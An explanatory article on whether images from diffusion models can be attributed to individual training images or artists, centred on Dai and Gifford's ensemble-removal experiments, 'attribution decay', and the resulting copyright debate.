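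The agreement does not hold for every noise seed or at every stage of training. Kadkhodaie and colleagues show a seed for which two models trained on 100,000 faces each diverged about halfway through generation and ended with different faces. Favero and colleagues repeated the experiment with only 2,048 faces in each set and compared the models throughout training. The two models generated nearly identical images until they began to copy training images, after which each model's output grew closer to its own training set.

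In *Diffusion models under low-noise regime*, Pavlova and Wei (2025) replicated the result with 100,000 faces and found similar results for two other training objectives. They then gave both models real photographs with noise added and compared the directions in which the models would move each picture. The directions agreed closely when there was a lot of noise, but their cosine similarity was only 0.55 at the lowest noise level, though the finished pictures still looked alike. The choice of training images therefore seems to affect the last fine corrections more than the overall picture.

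Mlodozeniec and colleagues found similar stability in the log-probabilities of generated pictures when they removed different halves of a large training set. If one model gave picture A a higher log-probability than picture B, models trained on other halves almost always did too. With enough training images, the loss and the ELBO also stopped depending on which half was removed, and this seemed to take fewer images for the ELBO than for the loss.

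This is compatible with their LDS tests, in which a retrained model predicted, with some success, which halves would give a picture the highest loss. A picture's loss can be nearly constant across halves while the tiny differences between them are still repeatable. For example, one picture might have a loss of 0.020 and another 0.030, with a change of half moving each loss by at most 0.0001.

Removing a random half of the data leaves plenty of images like the ones removed, but removing all of an artist's paintings may not. These experiments therefore don't show whether a single artist's work affects what the model generates.

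### An ensemble with removable members

Testing every artist in a collection by retraining would take one new model per artist. Dai and Gifford avoided this with a diffusion ensemble, a group of denoisers each trained separately on part of the data. At every denoising step, the ensemble averages its members' predictions. To remove an image or artist, they switch off every member trained on it, then generate the picture again from the same prompt and noise, averaging only the remaining members.

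Switching off those members must not remove any other unit as well. To ensure this, Dai and Gifford give each unit a codeword, a string of 0s and 1s with one digit for each member. A member trains on a unit if its digit in the unit's codeword is 1. Here is a code for six units and four members:

| Unit | Codeword | Members that train on it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1100 | 1 and 2 |
| B | 1010 | 1 and 3 |
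| C | 1001 | 1 and 4 |
| D | 0110 | 2 and 3 |
| E | 0101 | 2 and 4 |
| F | 0011 | 3 and 4 |

To remove A, we switch off members 1 and 2. Member 3 trained on B, D and F, and member 4 trained on C, E and F, so together they still cover the five other units. Suppose the four members predict noise of 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.7 at some pixel. The full ensemble predicts their average, 0.4. Without A, it predicts the average of members 3 and 4, which is 0.5.

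Dai and Gifford (2024), in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, prove that this always works if the codewords are all different and have the same number of 1s. Suppose removing A also removed B. Then every member that trained on B would also have trained on A. Since equally many members trained on each, they would be the same members, and A and B would share a codeword.

With $n$ members, there are $\binom{n}{n/2}$ codewords in which half of the digits are 1s, which is 6 for four members, 252 for ten and 705,432 for 22. Each extra member roughly doubles the number of codewords, so the number of members needed for $N$ units grows only like $\log N$. For a billion units, 33 members would be enough.

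Generating the pictures is still slow because the sampler must run again for each removal. In 2024, generating every alternative to one picture took a few minutes with 256 units to remove and a few days with 50,000.

In MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026), Gifford calls this the first exact method for large-scale deletion. The deletion is exact for the denoiser, because the remaining ensemble members never trained on the removed unit. But the 2024 ensembles for artworks, and some of those for faces, used Stable Diffusion's encoder and decoder. Dai and Gifford point out that this encoder and decoder had trained on a vast amount of data, possibly including the same images. For other face ensembles, they trained their own encoder and decoder on separate photographs.

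### How the counterfactual radius shrinks

Let $y$ be a generated picture and $y_{-i}$ the picture that the ensemble generates from the same noise without unit $i$. The counterfactual radius is the largest change that removing any one unit can cause:

$$\text{CR}(y) = \max_i\; d(y,\, y_{-i})$$

Dai and Gifford used two main distances $d$. One is the pixel distance, measured after enlarging all pictures to 256 by 256. The other is a semantic distance between embeddings from OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP.

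Dai and Gifford trained 24 ensembles on between 256 and 162,770 images from seven collections of digits, clothing, small photographs, faces and art. For each ensemble, they computed the radius of 25 to 100 generated pictures. The average radius fell roughly as a power of the training set size, which is a straight line when both are on logarithmic scales. They call this fall attribution decay. The fit had an $R^2$ of 0.85 for pixel distance and 0.59 for semantic distance, so size explains much of the difference between ensembles, but far from all.

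The radius is a maximum over all units, and a larger training set usually has more of them, so the radius would tend to grow if the individual effects stayed the same size. It shrinks instead, which makes the result more convincing.

Dai and Gifford ran five further checks, and in each the radii were significantly smaller for the largest training set than for the smallest:

| Check | Images | Training set sizes |
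|---|---|---|
| Retrain ordinary models without each image | Digits | 256 and 1,024 |
| Generate from text prompts | Faces | 712 to 162,770 |
| Generate by class | Digits | 256 to 8,192 |
| Remove the same proportion each time | Digits | 256 to 8,192 |
| Train for the same number of epochs | Faces | 10,627 and 162,770 |

The retraining check took 1,282 models: one for each removed image and one trained on everything, at both sizes.

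One image is 0.4% of a set of 256 but only 0.01% of a set of 8,192, so the effect of removing an image may have shrunk only because each removal was a smaller share of the data. Dai and Gifford checked this by keeping the proportion fixed. They split the digits at random into 96 units, each about 1% of the data. Removing about 85 digits from 8,192 still changed the pictures less than removing two or three from 256. Random groups of digits are easy to replace, though, because the remaining digits include many like them. An artist's paintings may be harder to replace if they have more in common with each other than with anything else in the collection.

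Most of the ensembles trained for roughly the same number of steps on each collection, so the smaller sets went through many more epochs. Copying starts after a number of steps proportional to the size of the training set, so with equal steps, a model trained on a small set is closer to copying, and we'd expect it to depend more on single images for that reason alone. Training for the same number of epochs removes this difference because the number of steps grows in proportion to the set, and the radii still shrank as the sets grew.

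The evidence is uneven across types of unit. In 16 of the ensembles, a unit was a single image. In six, it was every photograph of one person, and these all used CelebA, so they differ mainly in size. Only two ensembles used artists as units. One trained on 1,336 artworks from MetFaces, a collection of faces in art, and the other on 50,000 from ArtBench, a collection of paintings and other art in ten styles. The radii were clearly smaller for the larger set ($p < 10^{-22}$), but this doesn't show that size was the cause, because the collections also differ in subject. The MetFaces ensemble also generated noticeably blurrier pictures. Several ensembles trained on ArtBench subsets of different sizes would be better evidence about artists.

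In 2024, Dai and Gifford found a significant decline when they measured distance with OpenCLIP, an image-embedding network, or LPIPS, a measure of perceived difference, but not with DINOv2, another image-embedding network ($p = 0.06$). In the 2026 paper, the decline was also significant with DINOv2.

### Pictures with a radius of zero

With ordinary colour images, tiny numerical differences make a radius of exactly zero almost impossible, so Dai and Gifford trained an ensemble on digits whose pixels were only black or white. Of 3,731 generated digits, 14 (about one in 270) came out identical whichever unit they removed. Such images therefore exist, but this result is no evidence that they are common.

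According to the 2024 paper, this ensemble had 20 members, each trained on only a tenth of the data. The data was split into 190 units of about 316 digits, and just two members trained on each unit, so removing a unit switched off those two and left 18. Most of the other ensembles had 22 members that each trained on about half of the data, so removing a unit switched off 11 of them.

For full-colour pictures, Dai and Gifford suggested in 2024 treating a small enough radius as nearly unattributable, with the threshold depending on the context. Extrapolating the trend to a training set of 100 million images, they predicted a pixel distance of about 7, which they consider imperceptible. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a distance of 7 could mean that every colour value changes by about four levels out of 255, which few people would notice. It could also mean that one 16-by-16-pixel patch changes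 by a quarter of the full brightness range. That change could be visible, and the patch might be the part a copyright owner cares about.

The extrapolation also extends to a set more than 600 times as large as any tested. Commercial models train on up to about a billion images, roughly 6,000 times as many as the largest ensemble. We expect the radius to keep shrinking, but nobody has measured it at that scale.

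### What switching off half the members does

Switching off members removes a unit, but it also makes the ensemble smaller. Suppose each of $n$ members makes an independent random error with variance $v$, and no unit has any effect. Removing half of the members still changes the average prediction, because the errors no longer balance in the same way. The variance of the change is

$$v\left(\frac{2}{n} - \frac{1}{n}\right) = \frac{v}{n}$$

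With 22 members, the typical change is about a fifth of one member's error. The ensemble for black-and-white digits loses only two of its 20 members, so the typical change is about 7% of one member's error. This may partly explain why some of those digits didn't change at all.

Removing a unit also switches off half of the ensemble's members, which makes the test stricter for large training sets. If a picture barely changes even then, the unit probably matters little. The large radii for small sets are harder to interpret. Kadkhodaie and colleagues found that separately trained models agree more as training sets grow, so $v$ falls, and the radius would shrink even if single units had never mattered. Switching off the members for an unused codeword could serve as a control, because it shrinks the ensemble without removing any unit. The change in the picture would show how much of the radius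 comes from the smaller ensemble.

Removing a unit also changes the relative weight of the others. In the example with six units, half of the members normally train on each unit. Without A, both remaining members have trained on F, but B, C, D and E were each used to train only one of them. The result therefore differs slightly from a model with only A deleted and everything else unchanged.

Averaging may also hide influence that an ordinary model would show. This shouldn't matter much for small effects, because only half of the members train on any one image, but each of those members trains on half of the data and so gives the image twice the usual weight. Averaging could hide copying, however. If 11 members have memorised a photograph and the other 11 would generate a typical face, the average is a blend of the two, and the ensemble may never produce the photograph. A single network trained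 on everything might reproduce it exactly.

Dai and Gifford compared their ensembles with 24 ordinary models trained on the same data. The Fréchet inception distances rarely differed by much more than a factor of two, and the ensembles did relatively better as the training sets grew. This is good evidence that the ensembles are usable image generators, but not that ordinary models have equally small radii.

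Only the retraining check measures the radii of ordinary models, and it uses at most 1,024 training images of digits. It confirms that the radius shrinks as the training set grows from 256 to 1,024 images, but it can't confirm the small radii that the ensembles had at 50,000 or 162,770 images.

In 2024, Dai and Gifford took 384 training images and found, for each of 1,024 generated pictures, the eight whose removal changed it most. They did this twice, once by switching off members of a model ensemble and once by retraining. For 272 pictures with the first method and 283 with the second, at least one of those eight was also among the eight training images most similar to the picture. About 159 would be expected by chance. The totals are close, but the two methods could still have picked different images.

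In the same comparison, Dai and Gifford also tried a linear shortcut, which computes how the picture would start to change as members lose weight and extrapolates to switching them off. Its top eight included at least one of the most similar images for 838 pictures. This is a warning for attribution research, because the estimate looked far more convincing than the exact removal it was supposed to approximate.

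### Testing the nearest training image

Dai and Gifford tested the common practice of attributing a generated picture to the training image it most resembles. They removed the unit containing that image, generated the picture again, and found the new picture's nearest match in the full training set. If the match still comes from the removed unit, they reason, the ensemble could produce the resemblance without that unit, so the attribution was wrong.

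Removing a unit can also change the nearest match by accident, for instance because the ensemble is smaller. To correct for this, they repeated the test with randomly chosen units. Let $A$ be the event that the attribution is correct, and $B$ the event that an accidental change alters the match. The match survives the removal of its own unit only if neither event occurs:

$$p_1 = P(\text{not } A \text{ and not } B)$$

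The match survives the removal of a random unit with probability $p_2 \approx P(\text{not } B)$. If $A$ and $B$ are independent, then $p_1 \approx P(\text{not } A)\,p_2$, and the false attribution rate is

$$P(\text{not } A) \approx \frac{p_1}{p_2}$$

For example, if 60% of matches remain after their own unit is removed and 80% remain after a random unit is removed, the rate is 60/80, or 75%.

Independence is a strong assumption. Without it, the ratio is the share of wrong attributions only among pictures whose match is stable. Suppose half of the pictures have stable matches that are all wrong, and the other half have unstable matches that are all correct. Both probabilities are then 0.5, so the formula gives 100%, although only half of the attributions are wrong. If the stable matches are all correct and the unstable ones all wrong, it gives 0%, although half are still wrong.

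The rate rose with training set size for both pixel and semantic similarity. In two series of 62 ensembles, one trained on digits and the other on clothing, it rose almost without interruption, though at different speeds.

Paul Melcher, who has long worked in image licensing, concludes on the trade site Kaptur that for models trained on tens of thousands of images, the nearest match is "almost never the actual cause". That goes too far, even where the measured rate of false attributions is close to 100%. If the training set has two copies of a photograph, the generated picture may still match it after one copy is removed, and the test would count the attribution as false. A high rate therefore shows that ensembles rarely need the particular unit that contains the nearest image, but it doesn't show whether that image has anything to do with the resemblance.

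### From dispensable to unattributable

Dai told MIT that if removing a piece of data leaves the output unchanged, "then that piece of data didn't affect the output". If this holds for every piece, he argues, it makes little sense to attribute the output to any of them.

The two interchangeable photographs of the clock are a counterexample, because the generated clock depends on the pair but on neither photograph alone. Dai and Gifford cite Lewis's *Causation* for their definition, although Lewis didn't treat dependence as necessary for causation.

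Overlap of this kind may be common in large training sets, and Dai and Gifford suspect that it explains their result. They conjecture that the features a model relies on are spread redundantly over many training images, so the rest can make up for the loss of any one. Suppose a model learns a certain way of painting clouds if at least five artists in the training set use it, and 100 do. Leaving out any one of them changes nothing, and the model fails to learn the technique only if at least 96 are left out. A payment scheme based on Shapley values would still give each of the 100 an equal share of the credit, even though no single artist was necessary.

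If the conjecture is right, removing duplicates from a training set could make outputs easier to attribute, even though this is meant to reduce copying. The same decay should appear in other kinds of generative model, because the redundancy is in the data.

Dai and Gifford limit their claim to attribution to a single unit and accept that methods for larger groups remain useful. They note that if the whole training set counts as one unit, every picture is attributable to it. They think any useful grouping would have to be coarser than people or artists. Most tests of attribution methods remove large groups of images, so a method can pass them even when single units hardly matter.

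Dai and Gifford go further, claiming that better methods probably won't make it possible to attribute pictures to individual images, people or artists. Average radii can't establish that for every picture. They acknowledge that a model trained on a huge dataset can still generate an attributable picture, and cite near-copies from commercial-scale models at a rate of about one in a million. At that rate, a service that generates ten million pictures a day would produce about ten near-copies a day.

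News coverage often left out this limit. Gizmodo's *Artists Want to Prove Their Work Was Stolen by AI* reports that it is "impossible" to draw a direct causal link between a particular work and a diffusion model's outputs. Dai and Gifford claim in their title only that outputs are *often* unattributable.

Removing a file also doesn't remove every trace of the work. Melcher points out that a large collection contains reproductions, crops and descriptions of well-known paintings. Semafor gives the example of a model that might still produce a picture resembling a Picasso after all of his work was removed. If that happened, the model might have learned his style from files not labelled with his name, such as imitations, posters or photographs of museum rooms.

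In *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, Yavuz (2026) asked Dai about a similar case, David Hockney's painting *A Bigger Splash*. Dai called such scenarios speculative, but said that a model could still generate something similar if traces of the painting remained in the data. To test this, someone would have to find and remove parodies and reproductions of the painting as well as the original.

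The experiments with text prompts used faces, so they don't cover prompts that name an artist. With such a prompt, the model may rely on far fewer images than the size of the training set suggests, and an artist with a distinctive style might then matter a lot.

### The dispute over what it means for copyright

To prove infringement, a copyright owner must usually show that the defendant had access to the work. Dai and Gifford write that unattributability "ostensibly provides a refutation of access" if the developer collects enough data for attribution decay to appear. They cite an article on clean-room procedures, in which engineers write software without seeing the code they might be accused of copying.

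The clean-room comparison is weaker than it looks, because engineers in a clean room haven't seen the original, whereas the ensemble that generated the picture did train on the work. Only the ensemble with some members switched off resembles a clean room. A small radius is evidence that the picture could have been generated without one particular file, and so that any similarity may have another source, but it isn't evidence that the developer never had the file.

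The argument also considers only one owner at a time. If two owners each contribute a copy of the clock photograph, the developer can answer each claim by removing only that owner's copy and showing that the model still generates the clock. Both claims would fail, although the clock depends on the two copies together. Dai told Yavuz that if every artist joined a lawsuit and all their work was removed from the training data, the model wouldn't exist. He also called it ironic that, if training on people's data is infringement, "the more infringement you do, the less infringing the output is".

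Gifford thinks the findings bear on whether a model's outputs are derivative works, which adapt existing works and normally need the copyright owner's permission. He told MIT that they also raise questions about fair use, whether the outputs could themselves be copyrighted, and how to pay authors when nobody can trace an output to them.

He says that companies that want to claim their outputs don't infringe need to change their models so they can prove it. With a diffusion ensemble, a company could keep generating pictures until one has a small enough radius and release only that one. Melcher objects that this presents a model nobody can trace as an achievement in compliance, and that it would let companies use scale as a legal defense.

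The proposal would also be slow for large training sets. If computing one radius for 50,000 units takes a few days, a billion units would take well over a century on the same hardware. A company could use faster chips, group images by owner or use the linear shortcut, but the shortcut would lose the exactness that made the method attractive. Existing models such as Stable Diffusion have no members to switch off, so their developers would have to retrain to show that a picture doesn't depend on a particular owner's work.

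James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, is more cautious. He told MIT that if attribution worked, it would show whether an output resembled a protected work because of copying or coincidence. The study gives reason to think attribution will fail for the models people care about, so courts and technologists will need other ways to assess copying. On this reading, a failed attribution deprives the court of one kind of evidence but doesn't clear the developer.

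Melcher advises creators to stop relying on resemblance and to argue that generated images destroy the market for their work. In June 2025, Judge Alsup rejected that argument in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, holding that copyright doesn't protect authors from competition. Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Chhabria wrote that this kind of harm will often decide whether training is fair use. He still ruled for Meta, because the plaintiffs had not made the argument or supplied evidence for it.

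Melcher also argues that who contributed what must be recorded before training, because a trained model holds no information about which images produced which output. Records would help with payment, but the argument overstates the finding, because a developer with the training set can still remove a large group of images, retrain and measure the difference.

Yavuz points out that a company could show that an output is unattributable and still be liable for how it trained the model. EVOX Productions' training claim is an example. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) notes that courts disagree about when copying during training and deployment breaks the law, and that some have relied heavily on computer science research or expert witnesses. Dai and Gifford's experiments don't address whether a work was copied, so they wouldn't support a judge who read "unattributable" as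 "not copied."
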